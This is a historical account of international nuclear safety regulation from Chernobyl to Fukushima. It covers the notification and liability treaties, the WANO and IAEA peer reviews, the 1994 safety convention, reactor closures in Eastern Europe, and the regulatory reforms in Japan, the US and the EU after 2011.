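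The drafters knew this was the weak point. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on it because the state with the accident would itself judge whether the conditions held. Switzerland wanted the duty to begin whenever a government took steps to protect its own population. Under that test, the Soviet Union would have had to report by 27 April, when it evacuated the town of Pripyat next to the plant, a day before the alarm at Forsmark. The Dutch expert thought Article 1 already implied this, but it is not explicit in the text. In December 1987, the European Community adopted a trigger much like the Swiss one for its own members.

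Once the duty applies, Article 2 obliges the state to notify "forthwith" the countries that the release may reach, and the IAEA. It may do so directly or through the IAEA, which passes the news to all parties and member states (Article 4). There is no deadline in hours. Under Article 5 the state must then supply what it knows of:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved
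- the cause and the likely course of events
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, and how it will probably behave
- the weather, and the results of monitoring outside the plant
- the measures taken or planned to protect people

It must update this information as the emergency develops, answer affected states' questions as promptly as it reasonably can, and keep a contact point open around the clock. Argentina's expert noticed that the affected states have no duty to share their own measurements, although Europe had learned of Chernobyl through such measurements.

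Military accidents are only partly exempt. Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including reactors in warships and weapons factories, but not nuclear weapons or weapons tests. Most of the experts wanted to include both. Iran's expert complained that two countries had blocked the idea, and the United States openly opposed it, citing national security. As a compromise, Article 3 lets states report other accidents if they wish. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts said their governments would do so for weapons accidents. India's expert was not satisfied, arguing that if such accidents were as unlikely as the nuclear powers claimed, a duty to report them would not burden those powers.

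An accident that stays within one country's borders creates no duty at all. Three Mile Island would probably not have qualified.

The treaty has no penalties, and it gives the IAEA no power to investigate a suspected accident. If two states cannot settle a dispute about the treaty's meaning within a year, either may take it to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but Article 11 lets any state opt out of both when it joins. A party can also leave on a year's notice. These easy terms brought wide membership. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) lists 133 parties, four of them international organisations. North Korea is not on the list, but every UN member that runs a commercial nuclear power plant is.

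The assistance treaty is even looser. A state in trouble may ask other states for experts and equipment. They must promptly decide whether they can help, but may refuse. The requesting state directs the work on its own soil and may have to pay for it. Luxembourg's expert thought it unacceptable that a country that had caused an accident could send help to the neighbour it had contaminated and then demand repayment.

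### Has any state used it?

It is unclear whether any government has formally invoked the notification treaty, partly because the text does not prescribe a form for doing so. Fukushima was the largest test. Japan informed the IAEA within hours of the tsunami in March 2011 and went on sending reports, which it later described as following the convention. The basic duty to notify therefore worked, though in a country that had no wish to hide the accident. Other governments complained that the information was slow and lacked detail. In April the plant's owner began releasing about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea before Japan had properly warned its neighbours. South Korea protested, and Japan conceded that it should have told them earlier.

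A less cooperative case came in autumn 2017, when Europe again learned of a release from its own detectors, as it had at Forsmark in 1986. Monitoring stations across the continent picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that does not occur in nature. The IAEA asked its members where it came from, and none reported a release. A large group of European scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel, but Russia denied any accident there. The concentrations in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that Article 1 did not apply even if the scientists were right.

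### Who pays abroad

The Soviet Union compensated nobody outside its borders. Sweden and West Germany paid their own farmers for spoiled milk, meat and vegetables. The Paris Convention of 1960, for Western Europe, and the Vienna Convention of 1963, open to all, already dealt with claims for such damage, but the Soviet Union belonged to neither. Both make the operator of a plant liable without proof of fault, limit the amount, require insurance, and send all claims to the courts of one country, normally the one where the accident happened. Experts from Austria and Luxembourg had raised liability during the drafting in 1986, but the group left it out.

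The Paris and Vienna conventions on nuclear liability each protected victims only in their own member states, so an accident in a Paris country gave no rights to people in a Vienna country. In September 1988, governments adopted the Joint Protocol to close this gap. If a reactor in a Vienna state harms people in a Paris state, and both states have ratified the protocol, the victims can claim as if their own country belonged to the Vienna Convention. The same applies in reverse. Only one convention covers any given accident, the one that binds the state where the plant stands.

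The protocol took effect in 1992. It would not have helped a Swedish reindeer herder in 1986, because it creates no duties for states outside both conventions, and the Soviet Union, like the United States and Japan, belonged to neither. It also raised no liability limits, so the Vienna Convention's minimum remained five million dollars at the 1963 gold value. Chernobyl led to two treaties on warning and assistance within months. Compensation rules placed greater demands on states, and the protocol, which took more than two years, only linked existing treaties.

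### The operators and the designers

The experts who met in Vienna in August 1986 had only Soviet evidence about the cause. Legasov's delegation blamed the operators, and INSAG-1 largely repeated this, attributing the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors and violations" made worse by features of the reactor. The panel warned that some details would probably turn out to be wrong, and several did.

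INSAG-1 wrongly stated that safety procedures forbade running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts, because the panel had relied on remarks by Soviet experts in the week after the meeting. INSAG-1 also treated switching off the emergency cooling as a violation, but the chief engineer had authorised it and it did not affect the outcome. It claimed that an automatic shutdown, which the operators had disabled, would have saved the reactor. By 1992 the panel thought this shutdown might have destroyed the reactor a little sooner, because it would have used the same faulty rods.

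In August 1986, nobody had mentioned the fault in the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged it publicly in 1987, but engineers had found it in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants he would correct it but did not. A partial accident at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 had also shown how unstable the design could be, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it. As with Davis-Besse, the warning did not reach the people who needed it.

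INSAG-7 still faults the operators. They had withdrawn too many rods, and the panel criticized most harshly their decision to change the test on the spot. But nobody had explained to them the full purpose of the rule they broke on the number of rods. They thought it only kept the power even across the core. It also kept the void coefficient from becoming dangerously large. The computer that calculated the number of rods was 50 metres from the control desk and took ten to fifteen minutes to do it.

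The first version had protected the designers and the ministry behind them. In July 1987, well before the panel changed its mind, a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two of its engineers to ten years in a labour camp. The first version also suited Western nuclear professionals, who, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts, took up the Soviet emphasis on human error while trying to convince a worried public that such an accident could not happen at home. Meanwhile Soviet engineers were correcting the design of the remaining RBMK reactors by adding fixed absorbers, enriching the fuel further and making the control rods faster. The mistaken diagnosis therefore did less harm to the reactors than to the imprisoned men and to the judgement of foreign operators, who could treat the accident as someone else's problem.

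In 1995 Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test and served part of a ten-year sentence for it, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the panel's 1992 version still had the behaviour of the cooling water wrong. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, though he had been right about much of it.

In its first report, INSAG-1 (1986), the panel wrote that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as formal procedures. The term outlasted the report's account of the cause, and the panel gave it a report of its own in 1991. It means that everyone in an organisation, starting with the managers, gives safety the attention it deserves ahead of competing demands. In INSAG-1 the phrase came straight after a list of the operators' mistakes. By 1992 the panel was also applying it to the designers, the builders and the regulator, and it found fault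 with all of them. The idea spread quickly through the industry, perhaps partly because it is hard to measure. A regulator can check whether a valve has a position indicator more easily than it can prove that a company has the wrong attitude.

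## The safety convention and international peer review (1989–2010)

Chernobyl also harmed companies that had no part in it. Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987, and by 1990 Italy had shut its last reactors. Rees's argument that an accident at any American plant could ruin all American utilities now seemed to hold across borders. In October 1987 operators from many countries met in Paris and agreed to form an organisation. On 15 May 1989, in Moscow, about 140 delegates from 29 countries signed the charter of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). The hosts were Walter Marshall, chairman of the company that generated electricity for England and Wales, and Nikolai Lukonin, the Soviet minister for nuclear power.

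### INPO's method without INPO's leverage

WANO modelled many of its programmes on those of INPO, the American operators' institute, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. Operators report faults to WANO, which passes the lessons to other members. Since 1990 they have also supplied a common set of performance figures. In a peer review, engineers from other, usually foreign, companies spend a few weeks at a plant and compare how its staff run it with WANO's written objectives.

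WANO's *Our history* places the first review at the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. WANO (2003) reported the two hundredth, at the South Ukraine plant. WANO made reviews mandatory for members in 2006, and by 2010 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had received at least one. Peer review was a large change for the Soviet industry, which had kept secrets even from its own operators.

WANO's reviews were less frequent than the American ones. According to an IAEA description, WANO's long-term aim is to review each reactor once every six years, though it also encourages plants to host some kind of outside review every three years.

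WANO also had less power than INPO over a company that ignored its advice. The World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* explains that INPO deals with a single national regulator and refers unresolved findings to a board of the utilities' chief executives. WANO's members worked under some thirty regulators, some much weaker than others, and no insurer based their premiums on its findings, as American insurers did with INPO's. In a country with a weak regulator, a WANO team could be as critical of a plant as INPO had been of Peach Bottom without any effect.

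WANO kept its reports confidential for the same reason INPO did. The public perhaps lost more from this outside the United States, since few other regulators published assessments as detailed as the NRC's. *Two decades of WANO* quotes John Ritch, the head of the World Nuclear Association, calling WANO's work the industry's foundation stone and "largely unpublicized". Because so little of the work was public, outsiders could not check whether it was that important.

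### A treaty without technical standards

The treaties of 1986 dealt with warning and help after an accident. Klaus Töpfer, Germany's environment minister, had been pressing for a treaty on the safety of the reactors themselves, and in September 1991 the IAEA's members asked its staff to work on one. The Soviet bloc had collapsed, and Western governments were finding out how many of the bloc's older reactors now stood in countries with inexperienced regulators. According to the IAEA record of the final conference, a group of experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 to draft the treaty. Representatives of more than 80 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in Vienna on 17 June 1994.

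Governments disagreed about whether the treaty should contain technical standards. The IAEA had published safety codes since the 1970s on matters such as siting, design and operation, and some governments wanted binding rules like these. Measurable standards would have let a country show that a reactor across its border broke the treaty. Governments with large nuclear programmes mostly preferred general principles.

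Opponents of strict technical standards in the treaty had some good arguments. A rule written for a water-cooled reactor may make no sense for a gas-cooled one. Amending a treaty takes years, so its rules could fall behind what engineers learn from each serious incident. Operators who would otherwise have exceeded a legal minimum can come to treat it as a target. A strict standard would also have kept out the states whose reactors failed it, which were the states the others most wanted to bring in.

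The advocates of general principles won, and in IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) the parties commit themselves to "fundamental safety principles" instead of detailed standards. They describe the treaty as an "incentive Convention". They would have to explain their safety arrangements to one another regularly, and the drafters hoped that this would induce them to improve. The preamble reaffirms national responsibility. In an annex to the conference's Final Act, circulated with the treaty, the governments added that nothing in the treaty's implementation should "dilute" that responsibility.

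Many of the articles begin with the phrase "Each Contracting Party shall take the appropriate steps", which leaves the state to decide what is appropriate. The following obligations matter most for what came later:

- **Article 6** requires a state to review its existing reactors as soon as possible and make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If it cannot upgrade a reactor, it should plan to shut it down, but the timing may take account of energy needs and of social and economic effects.
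- **Article 8** requires an "effective separation" between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy.
- **Article 17** requires procedures for assessing the hazards of a site, and for reassessing them "as necessary".

India's case shows how little Article 8 could require. A. Gopalakrishnan chaired the conference's drafting committee while he headed India's nuclear regulator. After leaving the regulator, he complained publicly that it was not independent, because it answered to a commission whose chairman also ran the country's nuclear programme. India joined the convention in 2005 without changing this arrangement.

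The treaty covers only land-based civil power plants and the fuel and waste stored beside them. It omits research reactors, fuel factories and everything military, so it is narrower than the notification treaty of 1986. Governments adopted a separate treaty on radioactive waste in 1997. The safety convention needed 22 ratifications to take effect, including 17 from states with a working reactor. It entered into force on 24 October 1996 and had 78 member states by 2015.

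### How the parties review one another

The parties meet at least once every three years. About six months before a meeting, each government submits a national report that goes through its obligations one by one. Governments that have not met an obligation should describe what they are doing about it. The other governments send written questions about the report, and the reporting government answers them in writing. At the meeting in Vienna, the parties divide into groups (six in 2008), each of which includes countries with large nuclear programmes, countries with small ones and countries with no reactors. Each government presents its report to its group and takes further questions.

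Countries without reactors gain the most from this procedure. Austria or Ireland can question a neighbour about a particular plant, and the neighbour has to reply. A regulator may also discover its own gaps while writing the report. But governments judge each other's programmes on what each has chosen to report, without visiting any plants. Article 27 keeps the debates confidential, and the parties must adopt the published summary by consensus, so a government can block criticism of itself. If two parties disagree about what the treaty means, Article 29 only has them consult at a meeting, whereas the notification treaty also provided for optional arbitration. Kuwait, Mali, Nigeria and Sri Lanka submitted no report for the 2008 meeting, though none of them had a power reactor.

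The IAEA also kept sending its operational safety teams (OSART) to plants. In 2006 it combined several older services into the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), which examines regulators by comparing a country's laws, staff, licensing and inspections with the IAEA's safety standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the report of one of the first missions, describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from each other. By then there were four kinds of international review.

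| Review | Who asks for it | Who inspects | What the public sees | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSART (plants) | The government | About a dozen foreign experts and IAEA staff, for some three weeks | The report, usually after 90 days, unless the government objects | A return visit about 18 months later; no penalty |
| IRRS (regulators) | The government | Senior regulators from other countries and IAEA staff, for one to two weeks | The report, if the host agrees | A follow-up mission, if the host invites one |
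| WANO (plants) | The operator, as a duty of membership since 2006 | Engineers from other operators, for a few weeks | Nothing; the report goes to the operator | The operator writes a plan; WANO may check it later |
| Convention review meeting (countries) | The treaty, at least every three years | Other governments, on paper | Most national reports and an agreed summary | Further questions, then and at the next meeting |

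The IAEA reviews are the only ones whose findings outsiders can usually read, but they happen only when a government wants them. WANO reviews every plant but keeps its reviews secret. No reviewer in the table can close a reactor, fine its owner or publish a finding over the host's objection.

### How Western governments closed Soviet-designed reactors

Article 6 of the convention was meant to address the oldest Soviet-designed reactors. The most worrying were the RBMK, the type used at Chernobyl, and the VVER-440/230, an early model of the Soviet pressurised water reactor. The VVER-440/230 had no Western-style containment, and its emergency cooling could cope only with a small pipe break. After reunification in 1990, Germany shut the four that East Germany had been running at Greifswald.

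Bulgaria had four more at Kozloduy, on the Danube. In June 1991 an IAEA team found them in such poor condition that it advised the government against running them without major repairs. Bulgaria shut two for repairs, and the European Community paid for emergency help, much of which WANO organised. The foreign review was effective partly because funding came with it.

Western governments then offered money to get the reactors closed. At their Munich summit in 1992, the seven largest Western economies agreed on a programme of aid, and in 1993 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development set up a fund to administer some of it. The grants paid for urgent safety equipment in return for promises to close the reactors. Bulgaria promised to shut the four Kozloduy reactors by about 1998 if it had replacement power, but kept all of them running past that date. Ukraine agreed in December 1995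 to close Chernobyl, where three reactors had returned to service after the accident. It shut the last one in December 2000, after long arguments over how much the West would pay.

The prospect of joining the European Union had more effect. In 1999 the European Commission made clear that Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia would have to settle closure dates if they wanted to join. All three committed themselves to dates for at least some of their reactors that autumn, and in December EU leaders invited them to open membership negotiations. The accession treaties made the dates legally binding, and between 2002 and 2009 the three countries closed eight reactors:

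- Bulgaria closed two of the Kozloduy reactors at the end of 2002 and the other two on 31 December 2006, the day before it joined.
- Slovakia closed the two oldest reactors at its Bohunice plant, one at the end of 2006 and the other at the end of 2008.
- Lithuania closed the two RBMKs at Ignalina, at the end of 2004 and the end of 2009.

The EU accepted the newer Soviet-designed reactors in Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, where the operators had made extensive safety improvements.

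A comparison with countries outside the EU suggests that the membership condition mattered a lot. Russia and Armenia had the same duty under Article 6 of the convention. In 2010 Russia was still running eleven modified RBMKs and several of its oldest pressurised water reactors. Armenia, desperately short of electricity, had restarted a similar pressurised water reactor in an earthquake zone in 1995 and turned down an EU offer of €100 million towards closing it. The comparison is imperfect because Armenia needed power more urgently than Bulgaria did, but it is hard to find a reactor that closed because of the convention alone.

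Closing the reactors was expensive and unpopular. Ignalina produced about 70 percent of Lithuania's electricity. In a referendum in October 2008, nearly nine in ten voters wanted to keep it open, but the result was invalid because turnout fell just short of half. After Ignalina closed, Lithuania imported most of its power, much of it from Russia. In January 2009, when a dispute between Russia and Ukraine cut off gas supplies, Slovakia's government announced that it would restart the Bohunice reactor it had closed days earlier. The Commission objected that this would break the accession treaty, gas supplies resumed, and the reactor stayed shut. By 2020, the EU had provided nearly €4 billion in aid for decommissioning in the three countries.

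The closures did not always follow expert opinion either. In 2002 an IAEA mission praised the improvements at the third and fourth Kozloduy reactors, and many Bulgarians thought the EU was closing sound plants for political reasons. The EU believed nobody could bring the design up to Western standards at a reasonable cost. Its own members had no common binding safety rules at the time. In June 2009 they adopted a directive that put general principles much like the convention's into EU law, so the Commission could take a government to court for ignoring them.

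### The IAEA in Tokyo, June 2007

Japan had 54 working reactors in 2010, a competent industry and a government that took part in every kind of review. It is therefore a harder test of peer review than Bulgaria, where the problems were obvious. In June 2007, at Japan's invitation, ten senior regulators from nine countries came to Tokyo to examine the country's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French regulator, led the team. Over six days they read NISA's self-assessment, interviewed officials and, on 28 June, sent some members to watch an inspection at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on the west coast.

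The regulator, NISA, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power through its energy agency. The IAEA team concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of that agency and suggested only that Japanese law might make this clearer in future. But the team's own report gave reasons to doubt this. The minister signed the reactor licences. Many of NISA's officials were career civil servants of the ministry who would later move to its other departments, and government rules rotated staff every two or three years. The team found no recorded conflict between the bodies that reviewed licences and attributed this to consensus, though it could also have been a sign that none of them was scrutinising the licences closely.

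The reviewers noticed several weaknesses that mattered four years later. Japan had no legal rules on accidents beyond the design basis, because officials considered the plants safe enough without them. Operators decided for themselves whether to prepare for core damage, though NISA strongly urged them to. Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but the law allowed inspections only in set periods. Outside those periods, they depended partly on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the company. Japan had usually made no changes after events at foreign plants unless something similar happened at home. The companies' shared incident database had a section, closed to the regulator, with reports from WANO and INPO.

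Yet a minister who read only the summary would have learned little of this. The reviewers listed five matters for high priority, among them a staffing plan, better relations with industry and NISA's own management system. They left out accidents beyond the design basis and the limits on inspectors. Their advice on accidents beyond the design basis was only a suggestion, the weaker of their two grades of advice, and it asked NISA to "continue" its work. They also praised 17 good practices. Reviewers probably find it easier to encourage than to condemn when they are guests and their own agencies will host the next mission.

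The team's report does not mention tsunamis, largely because the team was examining how Japan regulated reactors in general, not whether a particular sea wall was high enough. Four months earlier, however, NISA had briefed the preparatory mission on Japan's new guide to earthquake design, issued in 2006, which also required operators to consider tsunamis. A reviewer could have asked who was checking the operators' tsunami estimates, and by when, without visiting a plant.

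On 16 July 2007, eighteen days after the visit to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a magnitude 6.8 earthquake shook the plant far more strongly than its designers had allowed for. The reactors shut down safely. World Nuclear News' *IAEA team arrives in Japan* reported that a team of six, led by Philippe Jamet of the IAEA, had arrived to inspect the damage. Jamet had given the closing remarks at the Tokyo mission. The IAEA issued that mission's report in December, and it did not mention the earthquake, although Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was the only plant the reviewers had visited.

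The other reviews would not have filled the gap. WANO had reviewed every plant, including Fukushima Daiichi, by 2010, but before 2011 its reviewers concentrated on how staff ran a plant and largely took the design as given. An IAEA plant team visited Fukushima Daini, a few miles down the coast from Daiichi, in 1992.

Japan's response to the advice it received is clearest on inspections. The IAEA did not review Japan's regulator again until January 2016, by which time Japan had abolished NISA. In the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted that mission, said that the 2007 mission had already raised the inspection problem and that Japan had never acted on it. The 2016 mission raised it again. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026), a third mission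 followed in January and February 2026.

In September 2010 Japan submitted its fifth report under the convention, the *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* (2010). It stated that Japan "has ensured implementation" of the convention, including the duty to have a regulatory body. NISA, the regulator whose independence Article 8 was meant to protect, wrote the report and so was describing its own position to other governments. The ministry's energy agency and the Federation of Electric Power Companies, the utilities' association, helped prepare it. The introduction opened with the government's policy of promoting nuclear power and listed the reassessment of earthquake safety at existing plants among the unfinished tasks. Other governments could send questions about the report. They met in Vienna to discuss the national reports on 4 April 2011, twenty-four days after the tsunami.

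## Fukushima: tighter national rules and a non-binding declaration (2011–2019)

Three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi had melted down by the time governments met in Vienna on 4 April 2011 to question one another's reports. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the plant, which stands on the Pacific coast about 220 kilometres north-east of Tokyo. On the afternoon of 11 March, three of its six reactors were running and the other three were shut for maintenance.

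### How three reactors melted

At 2:46 p.m. a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast. Control rods entered the running reactors and stopped the chain reaction within seconds. The shaking cut the plant off from the electricity grid, but its diesel generators started and the pumps kept removing decay heat. The IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, published in 2015, reports no sign that the shaking itself affected the main safety equipment.

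About fifty minutes later a wave some 14 metres high reached the plant. The ground around reactors 1 to 4 was only ten metres above the sea, and water flooded the basements that housed most of the generators and switchboards. Reactors 1 and 2 lost their batteries as well, so the operators had no lights or working gauges. They carried in batteries from parked cars to read a few instruments. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6, on slightly higher ground, kept working, and the staff used it to save reactors 5 and 6.

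The three running reactors failed one after another over the next four days. Reactor 1 had a cooling system that needed no pumps, but its valves closed as the power failed, and for hours the managers believed it was still working. The fuel began to melt that evening. Steam-driven pumps kept reactor 3 cool for about a day and a half and reactor 2 for nearly three days. Once those pumps stopped, the operators had to lower the pressure inside the reactors before fire engines could pump water in, and this took too long without electricity to open the valves.

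Hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew apart the building around reactor 1 on 12 March and the one around reactor 3 two days later. Reactor 4 had no fuel in its core, but its building also exploded because hydrogen from reactor 3 had reached it through a shared pipe. The containments of reactors 1, 2 and 3 all failed.

The government ordered everyone within 20 kilometres to leave. The IAEA counts more than 100,000 evacuees, while *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) gives a figure of over 160,000 people who fled. The higher counts include people who left without an order. Radiation killed nobody in the first weeks, but Fukushima Prefecture attributes more than 2,000 deaths, mostly of old people, to the strain of displacement.

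### What TEPCO and the regulator knew

TEPCO had calculated a wave of this size three years earlier. In 2002 a government research body had concluded that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. When TEPCO's engineers applied this finding to the plant in 2008, they got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Executives asked a society of civil engineers to study the method and built nothing in the meantime. TEPCO gave the figure to the regulator, NISA, on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. According to the IAEA, no Japanese rule required operators to reassess the natural hazards at their sites.

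There had also been a warning abroad. In December 1999 a storm flooded part of the Le Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment, though no radioactive material escaped. Blandford and May point out that people described the floods at both Le Blayais and Fukushima as once-in-a-thousand-years events, which they call misleading. If each of 200 sites faces one such event in a thousand years, we should expect about eight somewhere in the world over forty years.

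In December 2011 Japan's parliament appointed a commission of ten people from outside the government, led by the medical scientist Kiyoshi Kurokawa, to investigate the accident and gave it the power to demand evidence. In July 2012 the commission called the accident man-made and described the relationship between the regulators and the companies as regulatory capture, meaning that officials had come to serve the industry they were supposed to control. The companies knew more than the officials and used this advantage to delay or soften new requirements.

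For example, the commission reported that officials decided in 1993 that plants need not prepare for a long loss of all power, and asked the companies to help write the justification. After the attacks of September 2001, the American NRC required plants to prepare to keep their fuel cool even if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the site. The commission also reported that NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to Japanese operators.

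Some of the commission's conclusions remain in dispute. It could not rule out that the earthquake had damaged reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived, whereas the IAEA's experts found no evidence of this. In his preface to the English edition, Kurokawa traced the accident to habits of obedience and group loyalty in Japanese culture. Critics objected that this excused the people who had shelved the 2008 calculation. The IAEA also thought that some of the contributing factors were not unique to Japan, and critics had also accused the NRC of being captured by the industry it regulated.

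### Japan's new regulator

Parliament voted to replace the regulator before the commission had finished its work. Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds* quotes Kurokawa protesting that the cabinet had settled on a bill while his panel was still at work. Parliament amended the bill to give the new body more independence and passed it on 20 June 2012, about two weeks before the commission reported. The commission's public hearings may have influenced the amendments, but its report came too late to do so. Blandford and May, writing before the vote, blamed quarrels between the ruling and opposition parties for the delay of more than a year.

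The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened in September 2012. Five commissioners run it, and no minister can give them orders. The law attached it to the environment ministry. With some exceptions in the first five years, the law also barred NRA officials from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, as NISA's officials had routinely done.

The NRA's new standards took effect in July 2013. Each operator had to work out the largest earthquake and tsunami its site could plausibly face and build defences against them. It also had to install extra supplies of power and water that a single flood could not disable, a protected emergency centre and, for reactors like those at Fukushima, filtered vents to relieve pressure in the containment. Within five years it had to add a separate facility from which staff could cool the reactor after a terrorist attack. Before the accident the law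 had not let NISA apply new standards to old reactors, but the 2013 standards covered them too, and no reactor could run again without meeting them. By the end of 2019 nine reactors had restarted.

The NRA relaxed its deadline for anti-terrorism facilities once, then enforced it. In 2015 it decided that the five years would start only when it approved a plant's detailed construction plan. In April 2019 the companies told it that they would miss even the later dates, and it refused another extension. Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor at its Sendai plant in March 2020 because the facility there was unfinished. Reform of inspections, which IAEA reviewers had urged in 2007 and again in 2016, took longer. Parliament changed the law in 2017 to let inspectors look at anything at any time, and the new system began in April 2020.

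### The American orders and the 2019 vote

Unlike Japan, the United States already had an independent regulator, the NRC. Within two weeks of the tsunami, it appointed a task force of six senior staff, which reported in July 2011. The task force found no imminent danger at American plants but described the requirements for accidents beyond the design basis as a patchwork of binding rules and voluntary industry promises. The first of its twelve recommendations was to replace this patchwork with a coherent set of rules.

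On 12 March 2012 the NRC issued three orders. The most important required every plant to be able to cool its fuel and protect its containment after losing all normal and emergency electricity, even if every reactor on the site was affected at once. Another required better vents on about thirty reactors whose containments resembled those at Fukushima. The third required reliable gauges for the water in the pools that hold used fuel. During the accident the NRC's chairman had wrongly told Congress that one of the Japanese pools had run dry.

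The industry had already proposed a strategy called FLEX to satisfy the first order. In the first hours, a plant relies on its batteries and steam-driven pumps. Workers then bring portable pumps, generators and hoses from a store on the site and attach them to pre-installed connections. Finally, one of two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, sends larger equipment that should arrive within 24 hours. Portable equipment costs far less than rebuilding a plant, and it can help in accidents that nobody has foreseen. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, and other critics objected that operators could buy ordinary commercial machines that did not have to meet the standards for permanent safety equipment.

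Unlike Japan, the NRC did not require filtered vents. Its staff recommended filters in November 2012, but the commissioners decided in March 2013 to require stronger vents but not filters, and in 2015 they dropped the work on a filtering rule. The calculated benefit was smaller than the cost because the NRC already estimated that the chance of core damage was very low.

Seven years after the orders, the NRC turned them into a permanent regulation. In the meantime, it had required every site to recalculate its earthquake and flood hazards with modern methods, and at most sites some of the new flood estimates exceeded what the designers had assumed. The staff's draft of the regulation would have made operators protect the emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards. On 24 January 2019 the commissioners voted three to two to remove that requirement, so the general rule requires protection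 only against the hazards in each plant's original design basis.

The majority argued that the NRC could deal with the larger hazards plant by plant and had not justified a general backfit. Jeff Baran, one of the two dissenters, replied that plants could then prepare for outdated hazards instead of the real ones. The vote made the step after Fukushima smaller than the NRC's own staff had proposed, but it did not weaken an existing rule, because the stricter requirement had never been in force and the 2012 orders remained intact. The omitted requirement also addressed what had gone wrong in Japan, where TEPCO had a newer and higher hazard estimate and did not act on it.

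### Stress tests, a directive and Germany's exit

Europe's first response was a common set of tests for all the reactors in the European Union (EU), which EU leaders called for in late March 2011. In May, according to Industrial Info Resources, the 27 member states agreed on the tests for 143 reactors. Operators had to assess what would happen to each plant in an earthquake or flood worse than it was designed to withstand, and how long it could last without electricity or cooling water. The purpose of these "stress tests" was to find the point at which the fuel would start to overheat. National regulators checked the operators' answers, and in early 2012 teams from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports and visited some plants. Switzerland and Ukraine took part voluntarily.

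The reviewers recommended improvements at almost every plant, such as mobile generators and better earthquake instruments, but found no technical reason to close any reactor immediately. National governments kept control of the follow-up. Several also kept deliberate attacks, such as flying an airliner into a plant, out of the main tests because they treated them as a matter of national security. The tests still went further than the IAEA's reviews, because no member state could decline them and the reports were public. The UK government's *IAEA Action Plan UK progress report* (2013) describes the IAEA's offer to review national assessments as "superseded" within the EU.

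In July 2014 the EU amended its 2009 safety directive. New plants must now be able to prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid radioactive releases that are large or that come too early for people to be protected. Operators of older plants must make "reasonably practicable" improvements towards the same objective in good time. Regulators must have their own funding and staff, and every six years member states must review one another on a chosen topic, starting with the ageing of reactors. The directive was the most demanding international rule to follow Fukushima because the European Commission can enforce it in court, though it binds only EU members.

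Germany went much further than the directive required, though its decision changed less than it first appeared to. A 2002 law had limited how much more electricity each reactor could generate, and the last reactors would have reached their limits in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years. Days after the tsunami it suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors off the grid. Its technical advisers reported that German plants were better protected against flooding than Fukushima had been, but an ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade.

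In June 2011 the German parliament voted 513 to 79 to close eight reactors at once and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The final date was close to the one implied by the 2002 law, so the change from the policy of a year earlier was modest. The accident led Germany to reverse a loosening only a few months old and to close its oldest reactors sooner.

### Three drafts in Vienna

The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, tried to use the accident to strengthen international review of nuclear plants. He told a ministerial conference in June 2011 that the agency could review one nuclear plant in ten, chosen at random, over about three years. All member states would see the reports, and follow-up missions would check whether operators had carried out the recommendations. IAEA (2011) records his view that no treaty needed amending, because states could consent in advance, and notes broad support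 for his proposals from the governments present.

The ministers asked him to draft an action plan, and journalists obtained the successive drafts. Dahl's *UN atom body wants wider nuclear safety checks* described the first, Reuters (2011) the second, and Eco-Business' *UN nuclear safety proposals weakened* the third.

| Version | What it provided for plant reviews |
|---|---|
| Amano's speech, June 2011 | One plant in ten over about three years, chosen at random, with states consenting in advance |
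| First draft, August | One reactor in ten over three years; no random choice |
| Second draft, August | No numerical target; every nuclear state to host at least one mission in three years and "commit" to inviting reviews periodically |
| Third draft, 29 August | States "strongly encouraged to voluntarily host" reviews |
| Final plan, September | Voluntary reviews, on request; results made public only if the state consents |

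The IAEA's board adopted the plan on 13 September, and all the member states endorsed it the following week. Its twelve actions addressed areas including national safety assessments, emergency planning, regulators and safety standards. Canada's delegation called it "a timid response by the Agency". Germany said the plan fell short of its expectations, and Switzerland thought it a considerable step back from what many states had wanted in June.

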